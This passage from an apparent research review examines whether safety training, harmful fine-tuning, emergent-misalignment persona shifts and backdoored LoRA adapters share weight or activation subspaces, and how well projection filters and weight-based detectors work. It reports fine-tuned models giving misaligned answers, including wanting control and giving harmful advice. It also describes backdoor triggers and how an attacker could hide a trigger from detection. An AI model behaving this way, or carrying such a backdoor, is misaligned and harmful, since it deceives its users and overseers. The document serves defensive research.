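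The energy-kept ratio showed no sign that harmful updates use directions of their own. It rose in proportion to the number of directions, at the same rate for harmful and useful updates, so a quarter of the directions held roughly a quarter of either update's energy. Random subspaces of the same size held just as much.

Equal energy doesn't guarantee equal effects on behavior, so Ponkshe and colleagues also tested the filtered models. They measured usefulness as accuracy on grade-school math problems, and harmfulness by having another language model score each model's answers to AdvBench from 1 to 5. The table compares keeping the top quarter of directions from the alignment update with keeping a quarter of the directions from a random matrix.

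| Model | Math accuracy, before → after full update | Random quarter | Top quarter | Harm score, before → after full update | Random quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.05 | 3.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
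| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 1.91 | 2.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.40 | 1.56 |

The top alignment directions had a stronger effect than random ones in both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions in general, so an update along them changes behavior strongly whether the model is learning math or harmful behavior.

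The results for the two smallest models support this conclusion well. Those for the larger models are less clear, and the claim that the directions amplify both behaviors equally is stronger than the results justify. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter produced 36% of the full rise in harm, compared with 10% for the random quarter. For math, the shares were 40% and 30%, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy, which could easily be noise. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the top quarter increased harm more than the random quarter did, but it did not improve math accuracy more. The directions clearly aren't specific to safety, but they may still affect it more than they affect math.

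A quarter of the directions is also a large subspace, with 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 2 7B. The smallest subspace in the experiment held 1% of the directions, or about 40. Keeping only the part of the harmful update in that subspace gave a harm score of 1.81, barely above the aligned model's 1.74. If the harm in this update comes from a few directions, they are not the top directions of the alignment update. They could still be the top directions of the harmful update itself, which this experiment did not isolate.

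### Removing harm from a mixed update

To test a more realistic mixture of good and bad data, Ponkshe and colleagues replaced 20% of the math data with harmful answers and trained on the result. They then used orthogonal projection to remove the top alignment directions from the update. Harm and math accuracy fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the top directions reduced math accuracy faster than removing random ones did, but reduced harm at about the same rate. A defender would want harm to fall faster without a greater loss of math accuracy.

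Another test kept only the part of the mixed update inside the subspace. In Llama 2 7B, the full update gave a math accuracy of 0.30 and a harm score of 3.08. Keeping the top half of the directions reduced these to 0.25 and 2.15, and keeping a random half gave the same two figures. A filter like this broadly weakens what the model learned from the customer's file, including the math.

Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. In the two Qwen models they checked, scores on a broad test of knowledge barely changed under any projection, so the filtered models had not just become less capable. They also still answered nearly all harmless questions, so the lower harm scores did not come from refusing indiscriminately. Filtering one layer at a time, for ten layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, gave no better separation than filtering the whole model.

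### Which updates resemble each other?

Safety-specific directions might lie outside the top directions of the alignment update, so Ponkshe and colleagues searched more widely by measuring the mode subspace overlap between pairs of updates. For each update, they found the smallest set of directions that held a chosen share of its energy, and then computed the overlap between the two sets. If safety had a subspace of its own, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both use it, since the second undoes the first. Their updates could point in opposite directions without reducing the overlap, because an update and its negative span the same subspace.

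Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. Harmful and useful fine-tuning were the most similar, and in no layer of any model were harmful fine-tuning and alignment the closest pair. Part of the similarity between the two fine-tunes may come from the method, because both started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while alignment started from the base model and followed the developer's much longer process.

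That explanation doesn't fit the results for safety-tuned models. The harmful and useful fine-tunes again shared a starting point, but the useful and safety updates were the most similar pair. The harmful and safety data also came from the same collection, BeaverTails, which should have made those two updates more alike.

The safety-tuned models are a weaker test, however, because the safety tuning did not work well. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's aligned version scored 1.74. An update that adds so little safety may not show much about where safety is stored. Ponkshe and colleagues did repeat the weight experiments on Llama 3.2 1B with a different safety-training method, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The results followed the same pattern.

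All of these comparisons involve one source of harmful data and one useful skill. They are good evidence against the idea that alignment, safety tuning and harmful fine-tuning share a subspace that math training avoids. They are weaker evidence on whether several independent removals of safety training would resemble one another.

### How this fits with a refusal direction

Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar pattern in activations. They ran 5,000 math prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections through the models, then compared the subspaces that held most of the activ energy for each set. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the math subspace. This appears at first to contradict the evidence for a refusal direction.

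The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Two subspaces can overlap almost entirely and still have a small difference that matters a great deal to behavior. Suppose activations on harmful prompts vary along 100 directions and activations on math prompts also vary along 100, of which 99 are shared and the remaining two are perpendicular to each other. The overlap is 0.99, but the one direction along which only the harmful-prompt activations vary could still be enough to separate the two groups perfectly.

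Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can steer refusal along such directions in a given model. They dispute the further assumption that these directions belong to a stable subspace that encodes only safety and that a defender can edit without affecting anything else. Projection defenses depend on this assumption, even though steering a fixed model doesn't require it.

### Adding safety and filtering updates

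Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *LSSF*. They maintain that the safety subspace is low-rank, stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from a model's general abilities. Their method for restoring safety depends on these properties.

They built the subspace from activations instead of weight updates. They ran harmful requests with safe refusals through an aligned model, decomposed each layer's outputs, and kept the main output directions. To test whether this subspace isolates safety, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on jailbreak data to make it safer. The model became safer, but its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0, and its score for following instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the part of the safety update inside their subspace to the original model, it became as safe as the fully updated model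 and scored 68.5 on reasoning and 81.9 on following instructions.

This is evidence that a model can become safer without damage to its other abilities. Similarly, the one-example repair in *Safety at One Shot* stopped the Llama model trained on database queries from answering harmful requests, without lowering its score on the queries.

But Zhou and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues built their subspaces differently and measured different things. Zhou and colleagues added a safety component to a model and checked whether its existing abilities survived. Ponkshe and colleagues took new useful and harmful updates and checked how much of each lay in the subspace.

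A small example shows how both could be right. Let the safety component be uv₁ᵀ and a useful update be uv₂ᵀ, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular. Adding the safety component doesn't change the layer's output on the input v₂, so the useful skill is unharmed. But both updates produce outputs along u, so a filter that blocks u as an output direction removes the useful update completely.

The result that matters depends on the defense. Repairing a model after fine-tuning requires only a safety component that does little damage when added. Filtering a customer's update works only if useful learning stays out of the blocked directions, which the benchmark scores in *LSSF* don't establish. This could be tested by projecting useful updates onto the *LSSF* subspace and measuring how much of each update lies within it.

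### Why refusal looks so concentrated

Even the concentration of safety training is less distinctive than it first appears, as *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) shows by comparing the activations of base and aligned models on the same prompts. Aligned models normally receive prompts inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, while base models receive plain text. A simple comparison so mixes the effect of alignment with that of formatting.

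Giving both models the same template reduced the measured number of directions by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Llama 3.1 8B needed about 46 directions to hold 95% of the energy before this correction and 12 after it. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B needed 17 and 16. So the correction makes alignment look more concentrated.

But Nakamura also measured ordinary contrasts, such as English versus French and questions versus statements. These needed only 1.9 to 2.7 times as many directions in the two models tested. The shift between base and aligned models was also low-rank on harmless factual questions, at roughly 18 to 34 directions. The low rank is therefore probably mostly a general property of how language models represent concepts rather than something specific to safety.

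The directions still affect refusal. After Nakamura removed the top three from the activations in a band of middle layers, refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to zero in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. However, directions with more energy did not always matter more to refusal. In Llama, removing only the direction with the second-most energy did not reduce refusals.

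This is a reason for caution about the weight experiments too. Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by their energy in the alignment or safety update, so their filters would not have singled out lower-energy directions, even if some of them matter more to safety and less to math.

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) proposes a more mundane reason for the concentration of refusals. Refusals in training data tend to begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". The first tokens of N refusals form a matrix E with one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token. Each row has a 1 in the column of that refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere.

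No row has more than one 1, so the columns are perpendicular, and each squared singular value is just the number of refusals that begin with a particular token. The total energy is N, so the stable rank is

N / (number of refusals with the most common first token).

The gradient for the first token of each refusal, taken with respect to the final layer's activations, is (P − E)Mᵀ, where P holds the model's predicted probabilities, E marks the actual first tokens, and M is the matrix that turns activations into a score for each token. If 60 of 80 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank of E is 80/60, or about 1.3. If the 80 refusals are spread evenly over 16 different first tokens, it is 16. When most refusals open with the same token, the gradients for quite different requests tend to point in nearly the same direction.

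Labunets tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose refusal activations have a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. In one experiment, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different openings for the refusals, and compared the versions once each refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing a single refusal direction reduced their refusals by less. Because the experiment changed the training data directly, it is better evidence for the explanation than a correlation between existing models would be, but it covers only one small model and an artificial task. Labunets also doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defense.

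The same effect may account for some of the overlap in *Safety at One Shot*. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write the refusals in their main set, so many of them probably began alike. Most answers in harmful training data could likewise open with the same cheerful agreement, so a fair benign control for safety removal would need answers with equally uniform openings. Without it, researchers could mistake a direction produced by repetitive wording for one specific to harm.

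## Do persona shifts from different training data share a subspace?

A control experiment largely rules out wording as the explanation for persona shifts. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) revealed emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When the researchers trained on nearly the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

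Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why fine-tuning on a narrow task changes unrelated behavior. In the first, bad answers are evidence about the kind of author who would write them. For example, hiding a vulnerability in someone's program suggests a malicious author, but writing one for a teacher doesn't. Fine-tuning then strengthens a character the model can already represent, which affects its answers on every topic. In the second, training moves the weights in whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect unrelated behavior. A shared subspace is more likely under the first explanation, because different kinds of bad data would all strengthen the same character.

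The educational version is an imperfect control. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) found that models trained on it still write insecure code about as often and give some misaligned answers if their system prompt mentions a cybersecurity class. *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports a similar problem in models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. These models look aligned on the standard questions but become misaligned when the prompt mentions coding. An update that seems harmless in ordinary tests may therefore still contain a persona shift, which makes it a risky benign control.

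*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure-code training lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. However, Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who largely failed to reproduce emergent misalignment across open-weight models.

### Persona features in activations

The first explanation requires the model to contain a representation of a bad character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found candidates for this in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset caused broad misalignment, while matching datasets of correct answers did not.

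To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose average activation had increased the most. They then steered the original model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction made them less misaligned.

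The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. The change in its activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models. But the ten features did not increase in the same proportions across datasets. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features related to sarcasm, subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and insecure code had the most distinctive pattern. Behavior also differed by dataset, with models trained on code more likely to mention a desire for control and models trained on bad advice more likely to give harmful advice.

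Wang and colleagues also found that training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by 6,000 examples of insecure code. As with the one-example repair of refusals, this does not show that the second round of training reversed the weight changes made by the first.

Chen and colleagues (2025) represent a character more simply, with a persona vector. They build it like the refusal direction, but from text that shows a trait and text that doesn't. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, build their persona direction the same way from misaligned and aligned answers, so they need some model that already gives misaligned answers.

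### A persona subspace in the untouched model

Nadaf looked for the structure in the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model first answers a question under a neutral prompt. It then reads that same answer twice, once after a prompt that describes its author as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the author as careful. Subtracting the average activations of the careful reading from those of the reckless reading gives a vector of 5,120 numbers. Because the answer is identical in both readings, the difference must come from the prompt.

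Nadaf repeated this in 24 middle layers for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), which gave 288 differences per domain. The four strongest directions among these differences form that domain's persona subspace.

The average overlap between the subspaces of two domains was 0.513, far above the chance level of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The six pairs ranged from 0.479 to 0.545, so about half of each subspace still lies outside any one of the others. Nadaf then combined the four subspaces into a shared core of eight directions, which captured between 89% and 94% of each. Even four perpendicular subspaces would average 50% on this measure, because the core would contain half of their 16 directions.

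Subspaces for traits other than bad character also overlap across domains. As controls, Nadaf built similar subspaces for topic and for writing style, using contrasts such as formal and casual prose. The style subspaces overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, while the topic subspaces scored 0.455. The high style overlap is not surprising, because a formal register looks much the same in medicine and in finance. The overlap between the persona core and the style core is more informative. It was only 0.182, so most of the persona core is something other than style.

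None of these controls involves a harmless change of character, such as from a cheerful author to a gloomy one. The subspace might therefore represent character in general rather than bad character. It also partly overlaps with a direction that other researchers have linked to the model's usual assistant persona (average cosine of 0.565).

### How similar are the shifts after training?

Even if the untouched model has a shared subspace, fine-tuning on different data might not use it. Nadaf compared three published versions of the model, which Turner and colleagues had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice. After Nadaf removed a common component, the shifts in the three versions' activations agreed closely, with a sharing index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size.

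The agreement is strong, but the comparison is narrow. All three datasets consist of bad advice, and none contains code, which had the most distinctive pattern in the OpenAI experiments. Random adapters are also a weak control because they have not learned anything. Three adapters trained on good advice might also agree with one another, simply because they all learned to give advice in the same format.

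Drake and Eberstadt found much less agreement in Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from the same family. They compared persona directions from four datasets after whitening the activations. Whitening rescales the space so that directions in which activations always vary a lot don't dominate the comparison.

| Pair of datasets | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, retrained from different random seeds | 0.75 to 0.84 |
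| Insecure code and bad medical advice | 0.27 |
| Bad medical and risky financial advice | 0.12 |
| Insecure code and extreme-sports advice | 0.11 |
| Bad medical and extreme-sports advice | 0.10 |
| Risky financial and extreme-sports advice | 0.04 |
| Insecure code and risky financial advice | 0.03 |

These cosines aren't squared, so the most similar pair of different datasets shares about 7% of its energy (0.27²). Whitening reduced the cosine between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. Some of the agreement in Nadaf's results may likewise come from directions in which this model's activations vary strongly whatever the training data. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns the whole shift caused by fine-tuning and the other concerns the difference between misaligned and aligned answers.

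Drake and Eberstadt also removed persona directions to test whether they are shared across training data. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. Removing its own persona direction from the activations as it answered reduced this to 9.8%, but removing the direction found with insecure code did not reduce it. A defense that targeted only the insecure-code direction would therefore not have worked on this model.

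The behavior also spreads unevenly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate misaligned model for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread readily to new topics but less readily to new tasks. In a related experiment, a student model learned to imitate a teacher model's predictions on a fixed set of medical tutoring answers. The student gave misaligned answers to 65.2% of medical tutoring prompts when the teacher had learned bad medical tutoring, but 5.0% when the teacher had learned bad sports summaries, even though the student trained on the same text in both cases.

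Weak transfer may reflect the task rather than a separate subspace. Askin and colleagues point out that a request to summarize a passage leaves less room for a harmful answer than a request for financial advice. Their synthetic experiments avoid this problem by giving every task one answer that counts as aligned and one that counts as misaligned. In one experiment, training a small model on the misaligned answers for a single task raised the rate of misaligned answers on that task by 84 to 93 percentage points in every domain, but by about zero on a task with a different structure. These answers have no harmful meaning, however, so the model had no harmful persona to learn.

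Some evidence also suggests that a single fine-tune changes activations in similar ways across prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. This helps explain why narrow training has broad effects, but it doesn't show whether different datasets cause the same shift.

### Removing the subspace during training

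To test whether the persona subspace matters to training, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting a four-direction version of the subspace out of the activations in three middle layers. Nadaf turned the projection off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned without the subspace.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the persona subspace during training reduced the rate to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size gave 27.5%. The effect persisted after a second pass through the data and also appeared with extreme-sports advice, where the rate fell from 25.9% to zero. Because Nadaf fixed the subspace before this training, the result can't come from choosing directions after seeing which ones the harmful update used. The random control is still imperfect, because a small set of random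 directions contains much less of a typical activation than the persona directions do. Removing the persona directions is therefore a larger intervention.

The projection also removed the reckless style that the training was meant to teach, reducing the share of financial questions answered that way from 90.2% to zero. This was almost inevitable, because Nadaf measured the style with the same alignment score, and reckless financial advice is itself misaligned. A benign fine-tune kept all of its trained behavior under the projection, but the scoring method guaranteed that result too. The experiment shows that the projection prevents misalignment, but not whether it would preserve an unrelated skill.

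Adding the leading persona direction to the untouched model increased misalignment. The misalignment rate rose from 5.6% to 19.8% and then 45.4% as Nadaf increased the added vector from 20% to 30% of a typical activation's length. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. But when Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, the rate fell by only about a third. Either the finished model also expresses misalignment through other directions, or removing the subspace works less well after training.

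Casademunt and colleagues (2025) had already developed a similar method, concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations during training and restores them for testing. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model. Drake and Eberstadt tried a version that removes a single persona direction. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, but only to 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. This is better evidence than Nadaf's that the narrow behavior can remain when misalignment falls, although it comes from one training run.

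Pushing the activations away from the persona is a different operation, and it can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. The misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. Subtracting random directions instead gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

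Their explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose that fitting the bad data requires a persona component of 1. If steering subtracts 4, the weights must supply 5 to reach the same total, and when the steering stops after training, the component is 5. Chen and colleagues use the reverse effect as a defense by adding the persona vector during training, so the weights have less to supply. Projection sets the component to zero whatever the weights supply, so increasing it does not reduce the training loss.

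### Why the same projection fails on weights

A weight-space defense would have to block the persona subspace in the update instead of in the activations. Nadaf tried this by filtering the gradients of the matrices that write into the residual stream, the activations that every layer reads and adds to. The filter kept these matrices from changing their output along the persona directions.

The filter had no effect on misalignment. The filtered model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% for an otherwise identical unfiltered model, and it learned the narrow behavior equally well. By the criterion for necessity set out earlier, this refutes the claim that harmful updates must write along the persona directions. But training could still use those directions. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along them, the misalignment rate was 11.5%.

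The filter misses any update that writes in another direction if a later layer turns that direction into the persona direction. Projecting the persona direction out of the activations after that layer would remove the persona component wherever it came from.

A better weight-space filter might use the gradient of the persona component with respect to the weights, which accounts for the intervening layers and needs one backward pass per prompt. Nadaf did not build a filter from these gradients, so whether one would work is unknown. The gradient also varies with the prompt and the current weights, so a defender would need to cover many prompts and might have to recompute the directions during training.

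Nadaf also tried three edits after training or directly on the untouched model, and none removed the misalignment:

- The first looked for a direction that represents a misaligned assistant but not the ability to portray a villain. Deleting it from the weights reduced the ability to portray villains at least as much as it reduced misalignment.
- The second subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of the three published models. This component held only about 0.3% of each change, and subtracting it did not selectively reduce misalignment. Twelve random directions out of 5,120 would hold about 0.23%, so the updates barely favored the persona directions at all.
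- The third deleted the persona directions from the output of six matrices in the untouched model. Injecting the persona direction into the activations caused misalignment at the same strength as before. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the supposedly cleared directions.

Every edit, like the gradient filter, relied on the assumption that a direction in the activations could serve directly as an output direction for the weights, so these three failures are not independent. Together they are good evidence against that assumption, but they do not rule out a better choice of weight directions.

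### What do the weight updates have in common?

One way to find better directions is from actual weight updates. Nadaf took the strongest output directions from the updates of the three published models and combined them into an eight-direction subspace called the write core. A new fine-tune on bad financial advice had 17% of its B-factor energy in this core, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance.

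This is evidence of sharing in the weights, but most of the update lies outside the core. One of the models used to build the core was also trained on bad financial advice, so the test doesn't show that a core built from some kinds of bad data would capture a new kind. Nadaf also did not build a core from benign updates for comparison, so the overlap could reflect how this model learns in general, as with the shared directions among ordinary LoRA adapters.

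Nadaf tested the core as a target for defense by repeating the fine-tuning while preventing the matrices from writing into it. The main measure was the margin, defined as the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length. The margin is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio of the misaligned answer's probability to the aligned answer's by about 2.7.

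| Fine-tune | Margin for misaligned answers | Margin for portraying bad characters on request |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −34.61 | 9.31 |
| Write core blocked | −35.15 | 3.50 |
| Random subspace blocked | −34.76 | 9.56 |

Blocking the core reduced the first margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. But harmful fine-tuning had raised the same margin by about 30 nats in the published models, so the reduction is tiny. The share of answers judged misaligned fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, which could easily be noise with 700 answers per model. Blocking the core had a larger side effect on the second margin, which covers legitimate requests such as writing a villain's dialogue or explaining malware. That margin fell by almost two thirds. Nadaf tested only a complete block, so a partial one might offer a better trade-off.

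The gradients are another reason to doubt that these weight directions are specific to harm. Nadaf computed the first training step for several datasets and measured each step's cosine similarity with the gradient of the misalignment margin. A positive value means the step makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones.

| Data used for the first step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
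| The same code for a security course | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Ordinary helpful chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code with answers shuffled between requests | 0.0317 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Insecure code aligns with the misalignment direction much more than a random direction does, but less than ordinary chat does. The framing of the code has a consistent effect, which Nadaf detected by comparing the two versions question by question, but this effect is only about 7% as large as what the two versions have in common. A filter that blocked the misalignment direction would interfere with almost any fine-tuning.

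Longer training gave similar results. A mixture of four kinds of bad data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats on average, and a benign mixture of the same size raised it by 115. But 26.9% of answers were judged misaligned after the bad mixture, compared with 1.0% after the benign one. Most of the change in log-probability therefore has little to do with whether the model becomes misaligned, which is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the small margin effects above.

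All of Nadaf's results come from LoRA fine-tuning of one model, which does not reproduce the original effect well. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, so the contrast was absent or reversed. The bad-advice datasets produced much stronger misalignment, which makes the projection results more reliable than those that depend on the difference between the two versions of the code.

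Drake and Eberstadt show that the training method can greatly affect misalignment. In Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 10.4% of the time at rank 1, but only 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3%. They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the coding behavior separately, so it strengthens an existing persona that makes insecure code more likely. The weight updates fit this account. LoRA updates from insecure code lay along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code and about 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on either dataset. However, the effect of rank did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

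Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, but here the harm was spread over many directions of the update. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest directions in each weight matrix, misalignment rose steadily as they kept more, in tests of up to 256 directions. So an unrestricted update can spread this kind of harm over many directions, even though a single direction per matrix can be enough to produce a persona shift when LoRA imposes that limit.

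## Do backdoors with different triggers share a subspace?

Backdoors seem less likely than persona shifts to share a subspace, because each backdoor has to respond to its own trigger. Several studies nevertheless report similarities between the weight updates that create different backdoors. Some find that the updates have similar patterns of singular values, such as a few large ones and many small ones. Others find that the updates point in similar directions, which is the only one of these similarities that would give a projection defense a shared subspace to block.

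Two backdoor updates can have the same singular values without sharing a subspace. Suppose one update has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), and the other has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). Both have singular values 3 and 0, so they score the same on every measure of concentration. But their input directions are perpendicular, and so are their output directions, so their overlap is zero. A scanner that flags unusual singular values could catch both backdoors, but a filter that projects out the first update's directions would remove only the first. The same can happen in larger matrices, because rotating an update changes its directions but not its singular values.

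### Do poisoned adapters have a distinctive shape?

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector that relies mostly on shape. For each of three small language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B), they collected 400 benign LoRA adapters and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned adapters were trained on data in which 1%, 3% or 5% of the examples contained a trigger.

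They examined the four attention matrices in one late layer and computed five numbers for each update:

- the top singular value
- the overall size (the square root of the energy)
- the top singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

A simple classifier trained on the resulting 20 numbers then correctly labeled every one of the 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters in all three models.

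Size alone was a weak clue, with an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.61, depending on the model. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The top singular value's share did better, at 0.75 to 0.83, and kurtosis reached 0.98 in Llama.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to classify prompts as attacks or harmless. The poisoned adapters also learned to call an attack harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Lelle compared 30 poisoned adapters with four clean ones, then repeated the comparison on the 7-billion-parameter version with 19 poisoned and four clean adapters.

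| Measure | AUC, 1.5B model | AUC, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of update sizes across matrices | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Average update size | 0.983 | 0.684 |
| Average entropy in MLP matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 |
| Average participation ratio | 0.775 | 0.579 |

In the smaller model, measures based on size alone separated the adapters almost perfectly, while several measures of spectral concentration scored only 0.52 to 0.64. Both entropy and the participation ratio tended to be lower in the poisoned adapters, which means their updates were somewhat more concentrated. Lelle therefore goes too far in concluding that the results decisively reject the idea that a backdoor appears as a few dominant directions.

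The size result is also fragile. In the 1.5B model, the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest score among just four clean adapters. In the 7B model, changing the random seed affected the measure more than poisoning did. The threshold also didn't transfer between LoRA ranks. When Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to other 1.5B adapters, it missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

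### Could the training recipe or data explain these results?

Lelle trained the clean and poisoned adapters with the same settings, number of steps and underlying data, so the training recipe is unlikely to explain the result. But the poisoned adapters also had to learn an extra rule, and an equally arbitrary but harmless rule might have enlarged the updates just as much. Lelle did not train adapters on such a rule, so the experiment can't distinguish a backdoor from any other exception to the main task.

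A more serious concern about Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' study is its data. Their benign adapters came from eight datasets for tasks such as math, coding and question answering, while all their poisoned adapters used one of two triggers, "cf" or "Important update:". The adapters in the final test had new random seeds but the same datasets and triggers. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize these particular training sets. A better benchmark would pair each poisoned adapter with a clean one trained on the same examples without the poison, and test the classifier on triggers it had not encountered.

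Differences in training recipe can cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested a weight-based detector that flagged two of six clean models whose training recipe differed from that of the reference models. When all the updates were rescaled to the same size, the detector no longer flagged either model and still caught every backdoor. Khilar also cites TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoor detection, which concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and degrades significantly on large, complex ones.

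Even a reliable detector of this kind would reveal little about the direction of the updates. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared adapters by the cosine similarity of five summary statistics, not of the updates themselves. The choice of base model affected these similarities more than whether an adapter was poisoned. The researchers conclude that there is no universal cluster of poisoned adapters, even when adapters are compared by shape.

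### The trigger side and the payload side

A backdoor has to detect its trigger and then produce its payload, the behavior that the trigger switches on. In the weights, detection depends on input directions and the payload depends on output directions, though the two may be in different layers. Backdoors could therefore share input directions but not output directions, or the reverse.

Khilar's main experiment suggests that the part of an update that responds to the trigger is specific to each backdoor. The experiment measures how strongly an update to a model's early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless for finding a trigger, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in a few clean fine-tunes. After this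 correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two models with fewer than 500 million weights.

Most of what the updates had in common on the input side was also present in harmless updates, and the part that stood out differed for each trigger, which is a problem for a shared filter. But reversing all the early-layer changes that Khilar measured left the attack succeeding 97% of the time, so those changes are not what makes the backdoor work. An attacker who accounted for the measurement during training could also hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

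Backdoors trained with the same trigger phrase can respond to different words. Lelle's poisoned Qwen adapters reacted to almost any RFC number, with an average success rate of 96%, but reacted to similarly worded citations of other standards only 17% of the time. Adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same phrase, reacted to prompts beginning with the word "per". A defender who knew the poisoned phrase would still have to find out which part of it the model had learned.

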